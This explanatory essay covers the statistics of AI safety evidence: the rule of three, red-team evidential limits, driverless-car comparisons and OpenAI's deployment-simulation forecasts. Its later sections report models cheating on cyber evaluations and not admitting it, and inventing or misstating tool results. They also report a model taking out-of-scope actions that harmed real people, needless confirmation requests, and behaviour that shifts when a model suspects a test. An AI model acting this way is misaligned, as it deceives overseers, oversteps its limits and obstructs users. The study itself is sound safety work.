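Doctors call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had performed a particular operation more than 30 times without a serious complication. A surgeon who has lost none of 100 patients can rule out a death rate above 3%, but a rate just below that would still be too high for a routine operation.

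AdvBench, a widely used public test, has 520 harmful prompts. A model that passes all of them has an upper bound on its failure rate of 3 ÷ 520, or 0.58% (the exact formula gives 0.57%). Passing is good evidence that a model doesn't misbehave as often as once in 50 requests, but a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 would still pass the whole test 59% of the time.

For a model in public use, each year can count as one trial. The approximation fails when there are only a few trials, so the exact formula is needed. Seven years without a disaster, roughly the length of GPT-2's record, rule out only a yearly risk above 35%.

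### Harm that nobody notices

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who summarise medical studies, recommends two questions about any report of zero side effects: how thorough were the methods for detecting them, and how many patients did the researchers study, and for how long? The rule of three covers only the number of trials. To cover detection as well, let d be the probability that someone notices a harm that occurs and traces it to the model. Each trial then produces a known harm with probability p × d, and the bound becomes

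*95% upper bound on p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × d)*

If the software that grades the 520 answers detects only half of the harmful ones, the bound rises from 0.58% to 1.2%. If it detects one in ten, the bound is 5.8%.

Drug-safety reviewers make a similar allowance. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* describes a check in which they multiply the number of observed cases by up to ten, in case most went unreported. If no cases were observed, multiplying still gives zero, so the allowance has to go into the denominator, as it does here.

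In public use, d is hard to estimate because the number of undetected incidents is unknown. It also varies between users, and for GPT-2 it was probably much lower for governments than for amateurs. When d is close to zero, even a very long clean record provides almost no evidence of safety.

### The weight of a quiet year

A developer choosing between release and restriction usually needs to know which of two risk estimates the record favours. The measure for this is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. For n years without harm, it is

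*likelihood ratio = [(1 − lower yearly risk) ÷ (1 − higher yearly risk)]ⁿ*

The new odds between the two hypotheses are the earlier odds times this ratio. If some harms go unnoticed, each risk in the formula has to be multiplied by d first.

In the invented example used to compare release with restriction, the yearly risk of a $1 trillion loss was 0.5% with release and 0.3% with restriction. Suppose a company has released the model and two analysts disagree about which figure is the actual risk. A year without the loss is 0.997 ÷ 0.995, or 1.002, times as likely if the lower figure is correct. After one such year, someone who thought the two figures equally likely should give the lower one a probability of 50.05%.

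A record without harm would have to last about 1,150 years (ln 10 ÷ ln(0.997 ÷ 0.995)) to favour an annual risk of 0.3% over one of 0.5% by ten to one. If half of such harms would go unnoticed or untraced, it would take about 2,300 years. Even favouring zero risk over 0.5% by ten to one would take about 460 years without recorded harm. Watching many models at once would shorten the wait, but only if they all carried the same risk.

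GPT-2's record is strong evidence against the prediction that visible disaster was likely each year, but hardly any evidence against a yearly risk of 0.5%. Seven years without harm would be about 125 times as likely if the yearly risk were 0.3% as if it were 50%. They would be only 1.01 times as likely at 0.3% as at 0.5%.

Developers should not use an upper bound as their estimate of the risk. After one year without harm, the 95% upper bound on the yearly risk is 95%. If the harm would cost $1 trillion, a developer using that bound as its estimate would calculate an expected loss of $950 billion, which nobody believes. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using cautious upper bounds in decisions can backfire in this way. It recommends estimating the risk from everything already known about it, then updating that estimate. For a rare harm, a year without harm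 should barely change the estimate.

### What a clean red-team test can establish

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system produce harmful behaviour before others do. Kaur works at APIsec, a security company, and such companies could profit from the skilled testing the paper favours. But the main results follow from short formulas that anyone can check with a calculator, and they are correct under the paper's assumptions.

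An "evidential ceiling" is the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk on a fixed testing budget. For a fixed set of prompts, zero failures is the strongest possible evidence of safety, so the likelihood ratio of that result is the ceiling on evidence of safety. Regrading or reformatting the results afterwards cannot raise the ceiling.

Kaur mostly compares a given harm rate with half that rate, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The required number of clean prompts is then

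*n = ln(desired factor) ÷ ln[(1 − half the rate) ÷ (1 − the rate)]*

For a harm rate of 1%, this gives 138 prompts for a twofold update towards safety and 458 for a tenfold one. Each time the harm becomes ten times rarer, the test has to be about ten times larger:

| Higher harm rate | Twofold update | Tenfold update | Hundredfold update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
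| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column applies depends on how bad each of the two errors would be. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the developer starts from even odds, it needs the hundredfold update. AdvBench has too few prompts for that even at a harm rate of 1%. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is enough at 1% but far too few at 0.1%.

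Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the most that a developer could run. With that many, a run without harm can give a twofold update only if the harm rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000, and a tenfold update only if it is above 4.6 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that the rate at which models help with biological weapons falls below these limits, since nobody has reliable figures for it. Kaur argues that if the rate of a harm does fall below them, developers should stop building larger tests for that harm and rely on other kinds of evidence.

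#### One failure against a clean sheet

Kaur shows that whether one observed failure is stronger evidence than a record without harm depends on the harm rate, although people tend to assume the failure always is. For 520 prompts, the two are equally strong evidence when the higher of the two harm rates being compared is about 0.13%. Above that, the record without harm is stronger evidence, and below it the failure is.

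When a harm is common, even a test with one failure can favour the lower of two possible rates. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a test of 520 prompts with no failures favours the lower rate by almost 14 to one, and a test with one failure still favours it by about seven to one, because a 1% rate should produce about five failures. When the lower rate is half the higher, one failure favours the higher rate only if the higher rate is below about 0.27%. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, for instance, a test with no failures favours the lower rate by 1.3 to one, while a test with one failure favours the higher rate by 1.5 to one.

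When a harm is very rare, a test with no failures provides almost no evidence about which of the two rates is correct, but a single failure still favours the higher rate by nearly two to one. The ratio is no larger because the higher rate is only twice the lower. If the two rates were one in 1,000 and one in a million, a single failure in 520 prompts would favour the higher rate by about 600 to one, while no failures would favour the lower by only 1.7 to one. A failure can also establish that the model is capable of a harmful act. Once testers have reproduced a working attack, no number of harmless runs elsewhere can show that the model lacks the ability.

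#### Why a high success rate can be worthless

Kaur argues that the red-team success rates developers often report are the wrong figures, because a failed attack is informative only if it would probably have succeeded against a dangerous model and probably failed against a safe one.

Suppose a red team breaks 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a new model, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or nine to one in favour of safety. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to favour a harm rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1% as strongly. A second team also breaks 90% of dangerous models, but it breaks 85% of acceptable ones too. Five failed campaigns by this team favour safety by only 7.6 to one, less than one failed campaign by the first. If a team broke 90% of both, its failures would not be evidence either way. These rates are illustrative,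 and Kaur did not measure them for any real red team.

To learn its own rates, a red team has to attack one reference model that definitely has the dangerous ability and another that is known to be acceptably safe. The safe one is harder to obtain. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build dangerous reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Without that figure, a reader cannot tell whether a red team found nothing because the model is safe or because the team is ineffective.

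#### When 520 prompts are fewer than 520

All these numbers depend on the trials being independent, and prompts rarely are. Many are rewordings of one another, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The rule of three then gives a bound of about 2% instead of 0.58%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a fuller statistical model where the clustering matters.

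The same problem arises when a skilled attacker sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply. Those messages make up one trial, and counting them as a hundred would make a clean result look far stronger than it is. An independent repeat requires a different person who starts over without the first attacker's notes.

Developers seldom publish enough for outsiders to make these corrections. In a preliminary look at nine public reports on frontier models, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both failures and trials, and none reported with a description of how the trials depended on one another.

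### A billion hours without failure

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software decades ago. For civil aircraft, the usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how anyone could show that a program met this requirement.

They considered an observer who starts out knowing nothing about how often the program fails. After the program has run for T hours without failing, this observer should put the probability that it survives another t hours at

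*T ÷ (T + t)*

When t equals T, the probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is only 10%. To expect even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch a billion such hours, which would take about 114,000 years with a single machine.

An observer who already has good reason to trust the program needs less testing, but most of their confidence then comes from that earlier belief. In one example, an engineer wants to conclude that a program has even odds of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. The engineer has to believe roughly that before testing starts.

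A developer might base that earlier belief on its own history. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has succeeded in all n previous uses, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Five safe releases would leave a one-in-seven chance that the sixth is unsafe. They thought such figures were probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from the old ones in ways that matter. This concern applies to AI developers, whose successive models differ a good deal.

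When engineers fix a fault, they may introduce another, so they need a new period without failure before they can trust the program even as much as they did before the fix. AI developers retrain and replace their models every few months, which leaves little time for any one version to build a record.

Cheap computing has since made very long simulated tests possible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back on their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that this had shifted doubt towards the test itself, including whether the program that checks the results can detect a failure. Automated red-teaming has the same weakness, because it can raise n enormously without raising d.

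They also rejected the idea that their work had set one numerical limit for all software. What testers can show depends on the system and on how much evidence they can gather. When that evidence is insufficient, engineers can design the software's surroundings so that safety does not depend on the software alone. British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s, for example, ruled out assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, so any further protection had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

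### How driverless cars got an answer

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. This is the rule of three again, since 3 ÷ 275 million is about 1.09 per 100 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Driverless cars are still a more hopeful case, because their developers could also learn from less serious harms.

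If self-driving cars were truly 20% safer than human drivers, it would take 11 billion miles and about 500 years of driving to demonstrate this reliably. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

The distances were much shorter for more common harms. Without any failures, 3.9 million miles would be enough to show that a car matched the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million would be enough for reported crashes. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on an engineers' mailing list, argued for counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags keep many crashes from killing anyone, and they would still do so with a computer driving.

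Ten years later, in June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, close to Kalra and Paddock's minimum for deaths. That was enough to compare injury rates. Waymo calculated that its cars had been in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. There were about three of these serious crashes, instead of an expected 58. Waymo says it still has not driven far enough to judge deaths separately.

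These are the company's own calculations, although it publishes the data behind them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, separately checked Waymo's record using data from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. The result for all crashes varied by city, with 76% fewer in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

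Much of the work in the IIHS study went into making crash counts for human drivers and companies comparable. Around half of all human crashes and a third of those with injuries are never reported to the police, whereas companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage. If people report half their crashes and a company reports all of its own, the company will appear to crash twice as often even when its driving is equally safe. The researchers therefore read the reports of 736 incidents and kept only the 22% that an ordinary driver would probably have reported. AI developers face a similar distortion, since a company that looks hard for misuse of its model will find more than one that does not look.

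The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period and often drove empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%. The comparison still holds only for the kinds of roads where the cars drove.

### A missing ladder

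Minor crashes, injuries and serious injuries give evidence about the risk of deaths because much the same events lead to all of them, and each is common enough to measure before the next most severe outcome. A car that brakes late will cause many minor crashes, injure some people and occasionally kill someone, with speed and luck making much of the difference. Even in ordinary accidents, the ratios between outcomes of different severity are uncertain. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a guideline for intensive care units in India, notes that the famous "law" of 300 near misses for every 29 minor injuries and one major injury was originally only an estimate.

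Catastrophic misuse of AI may have no such ladder, because the severity of an attack depends largely on what the attacker wants. A person who uses a model to write phishing emails is not attempting a poisoning. Ten thousand cases of petty fraud could show that people misuse the model and that its safeguards sometimes fail, but they would be little evidence of how many users want to kill on a large scale or could manage it. A developer could also cut petty fraud by 82% and leave the risk of a biological attack unchanged.

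The ability to cause harm can also appear suddenly. If making a weapon takes five difficult steps and a model can help with only four, there may be no attacks until a better model helps with the fifth. The earlier model's clean record would be accurate but useless for predicting harm from the better one. Attackers also adapt and share what they learn. One person who finds a way around a model's safeguards can pass it to thousands of others within a day, so a million earlier safe conversations may amount to far fewer than a million independent trials.

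The gap is probably smaller for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Criminals break into computers all the time, and some of the techniques that work against a small firm also work against a power company. Counting small intrusions might therefore reveal a growing danger before a disaster happens, if tests confirm that small and large attacks are linked. There are few small biological attacks to count, and anyone preparing a large one has good reason to hide the early steps.

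Waymo also addressed the scarcity of deaths by reconstructing fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These tests resemble Kaur's discriminating red team, since they concentrate on situations where a bad driver is known to fail. But they required real fatal crashes to reconstruct, and there is no comparable set of past cases for catastrophic AI misuse.

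## Tests before release and how well they predict behaviour

A developer cannot wait for years of safe use before it releases a model, so it relies on tests, usually capability tests, red-teaming and safeguard tests. None of these measures how often a model will misbehave after release. Researchers have recently begun to forecast that rate, and OpenAI has checked some of its forecasts against real use.

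### What the usual tests measure

A capability test measures what a model can do, often with its protections switched off. In one such test in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI ran the test without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. A model that fails a thorough test of this kind is unlikely to be dangerous with safeguards added. Because the test leaves out the safeguards, it can't show whether they would make a model that passes safe to release.

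Capability scores can also be too high when models cheat. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that UK AISI ran five leading models through 475 test runs each, and that all five cheated, for instance by looking up answers online. When UK AISI asked the models afterwards, they admitted the cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. UK AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitoring program may have missed some cases.

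Red-teaming can prove that a failure exists, but not how common it will be. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) points out that automated red-teaming shifts its effort towards prompts that work, so its results no longer reflect any independent population of prompts. For example, a red team's success in 30 of 100 attempts doesn't mean that 30% of attackers will succeed.

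An attack's measured success rate also depends on the grader. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran attacks on two open models with AdvBench's 520 harmful prompts and had eight automated graders judge the same answers. For one attack on Llama-3, one grader counted 1.9% of the answers as harmful and another counted 7.7%. Llama-3 looked safer than Llama-2 under the first grader and more dangerous under the second, while a human reader found little difference between the two models. The eight graders agreed on most answers, but the 112 on which they disagreed included 39 of the 48 that the human reader considered harmful. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not define harm.

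A safeguard test measures how much effort it takes to get past a model's protections. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's experts needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. They still found some way around every system they tested. A safeguard that takes experts several hours to bypass will stop most casual users but not a well-funded group. The test doesn't measure how many people of each kind will try, or whether the answers they obtain would help them do harm, which is what uplift trials test.

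### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's approach starts from what users have already asked. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe it in five steps:

1. Sample real conversations. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with its current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
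2. Generate new replies. The unreleased model writes the next reply in each conversation, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Look for new problems. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet listed.
4. Make the forecast. The developer fixes a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour, in this case a written instruction to a language model. The share of simulated replies that the grader flags is the forecast for real use.
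5. Check the forecast. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model. It checks whether the audit missed an important problem, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predicted rates were.

The sample contains prompts that users actually typed, so evaluators don't have to guess which ones will cause trouble. The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it may miss problems that build up over several exchanges, although early experiments with several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

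Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, of which eleven were forms of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a web search. They left out business accounts, software that calls the model directly, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. The measured rates therefore describe only part of ChatGPT's use, and may miss people planning crimes, who have an obvious reason not to share their data.

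For GPT-5.4, the team preregistered three hypotheses, which means that it filed them before looking at the outcomes:

- The simulation forecasts rates better than assuming that each rate will stay where it was for the previous model.
- It forecasts rates better than OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts test, which reuses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more.

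### How the forecasts compared with real use

The simulation did best at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Challenging Prompts covers nine of the 20 categories. Across three model changes, the real rate in these nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

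That comparison slightly overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where its prompts had drawn no bad replies from any of the models and so gave no basis for predicting a direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. Nine of the 13 cases also come from earlier releases, for which the team made its predictions in retrospect.

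Across 60 forecasts, one for each category in each of three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. But the correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4's actual rates ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 replies, and any forecast that ranks the categories roughly correctly will correlate well with them. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for forecasts that reuse GPT-5.2's rates.

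The first hypothesis compared these two forecasts directly, using a score that measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were right. If a forecaster predicts a rate of p and the graders flag K replies out of N, the score is

*−[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N*

and lower is better. The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, so the result did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66).

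GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many respects, so it was hard for the simulation to predict more accurately than a forecast of "no change". The simulation came closer than that forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. A developer can't choose the better method for each category because it doesn't know before release which rates will change.

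These six categories show the range of results, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
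| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly how much more often GPT-5.4 would misreport what its tools had done. It failed badly on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation forecast an 85% drop, and a developer relying on that number would have thought the problem was nearly solved. The rate actually tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

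The final analysis supported the second hypothesis, that the simulation beats Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but it used forecasts revised after GPT-5.4's release. The team filed its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. These were the only forecasts available when OpenAI released the model, and they did not clearly beat either alternative. Their advantage over Challenging Prompts was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts, which gave p = 0.006. Once it had seen the outcomes, it found a mistake that had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was, and correcting this raised the p-value to 0.047. Williams and colleagues say that nobody should call this result confirmatory.

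### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people use the new model differently, or because the simulated setting differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran the simulation again after release, with GPT-5.4 answering messages from its own users instead of GPT-5.2's. Call the rate from this second run the rerun rate. Then

*forecast ÷ actual = (forecast ÷ rerun) × (rerun ÷ actual)*

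The first ratio reflects the change in conversations, and the second reflects flaws in the simulated setting. The two errors can partly cancel, so a forecast may be accurate even when both are present.

The simulated setting caused most of the largest errors. If the simulation had copied the product perfectly, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The team suspects the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software than ChatGPT used, a difference it has since corrected. A developer could look for such flaws before release by having its current model answer users' past messages again in the simulation. If the rates don't match those already recorded for that model, something is wrong with the simulation.

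Simulation is harder for agents, meaning models that edit files, run programs and send requests over many steps. An unreleased model cannot safely act on live systems, so another language model has to simulate the tools. OpenAI tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, giving the simulator the original session, a copy of the code and examples of real tool output. A judging model, shown one real and one simulated continuation, mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked these aids, the figure was 11.6%. The simulated sessions looked realistic, but OpenAI's paper does not check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 in this setting against later use.

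Outside researchers can run a weaker version of the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical forecast based on WildChat was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when OpenAI used its own recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time.

### The smallest problem the audit could find

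The threshold of about 0.003% in the third hypothesis comes from a calculation like the one behind the rule of three. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each. The threshold θ is therefore the smallest rate for which

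*probability of fewer than 10 cases in 700,000 ≤ 0.005*

This gives θ = 0.00286%, at which the sample would contain about 20 cases on average. The rule of three would give a limit nearly seven times lower, but it applies only if one case is enough to identify a new problem in the audit.

The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, which is consistent with the third hypothesis. The strength of this result depends on whether the audit detects everything that occurs ten times, and there is little evidence that it does. In one retrospective test, it would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared, but that problem was fairly common.

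On a service that sends a billion replies a day, a problem that affects just under 0.00286% of them could occur more than 28,000 times a day.

### Extrapolating to rarer failures

A test that counts failures can't measure the rate of a failure too rare to appear in its sample. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that a single reply shows the unwanted behaviour. A model that refuses a prompt 9,999 times in 10,000 would almost certainly pass an ordinary test on it, even though the prompt's elicitation probability is one in 10,000.

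The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues first turn each elicitation probability p into a score,

*ψ = −ln(−ln p)*

which is higher for riskier prompts. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts with scores above ψ, the theory suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

*ln S(ψ) = aψ + b*

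They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. In a deployment with n prompts, the worst should score about as high as the level that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives

*ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) ÷ a*

and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns this back into a probability.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). This tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, and on the fitted line each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third. At 100,000 prompts the exponent is about 1.8, so the worst prompt would produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each would probably have found nothing.

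Small probabilities also add up across prompts. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad reply, the chance of at least one bad reply is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they went from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was still about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

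To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. A smaller experiment counted any reply containing the key information. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

All of this assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same population. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model, and their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than their tests.

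#### What later tests found

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real WildChat prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested, by a factor of about 60 in one example chosen because its error was large.

They identify two reasons why forecasts can be too low. The highest scores may curve upwards instead of following a straight line, or the test may lack a rare kind of prompt that people use after release. They built an example of the second, a game in which users try to extract a password from a model. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The line fitted to the test scores then reflected only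 the risk from ordinary prompts and missed the risk from these attacks. A better formula cannot fix this if scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model to make its risk easier to forecast. In the password game, this reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold and made leaks far less likely. A lighter form of training reduced the error about threefold on the toxic prompts. They tried this only on models much smaller than frontier models, and they warn that training against a risk score can lower the score without making the model safer.

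Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They measured the probability of harmful replies to 7,725 prompts, and estimates from 30% of the prompts accurately predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70%. This was a much easier test, though, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and both would have contained versions of the same requests. The prompts were 25 rewordings each of 309 requests, divided at random.

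Angell and colleagues also found that tests that take one reply per prompt can miss harmful behaviour. The small open model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once, but to 74% of them at least once when asked each one 10,000 times. Innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. To measure such small probabilities, they sampled replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weighted each reply by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model.

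Eshra and colleagues estimate how often rare failures happen by working in stages. For example, they find the worst tenth of prompts, then the worst tenth of prompts like those, and multiply the shares, so three stages can estimate the probability of a one-in-1,000 event. Their method needed as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models produce extremely long replies. But the prompts are strings of words generated by a formula, and the researchers say the results are for comparing models, not estimating rates in real use.

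### When a model recognises the test

Every test so far depends on a model behaving the same way in a test as in real use, which is doubtful if the model can tell the difference. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

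If an unsafe model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the trials it recognises can't be used to distinguish it from a safe model, and only the remaining trials count towards the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% if the model recognises none of them as tests and 7.5% if it recognises 96%. The 7.5% figure is a worst case, because a model may recognise a test and behave no differently.

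Developers have published little about how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

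A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would in real use. In AISI's test of Mythos 5, the model took actions outside the scope of the task in nine of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. This belief could make the model behave worse in a test than in real use. But the model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model suspects a test.

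Deployment simulation reduces this problem because its prompts come from real users. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of conventional test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. For simulated deployments, all three of their measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use.

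The simulation's graders have a related weakness. They look for some kinds of deception by reading the model's written reasoning, so they may miss deception by a model that leaves its intentions out of that reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected. If measured deception falls from one model to the next, the new model could therefore be more honest, or its reasoning could simply reveal less.

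### Which release questions the tests can answer

A developer can usefully estimate before release whether a new model will invent search results more often than the old one, because the behaviour is common enough to count, ordinary users encounter it, and the forecast can be checked within weeks. A sensible release rule would allow for forecast errors of at least fivefold, and for larger ones until the simulation has reproduced the current model's known rates. The developer should also compare each forecast with the current model's rate and investigate when they differ widely, since either could be closer to the new model's actual rate.

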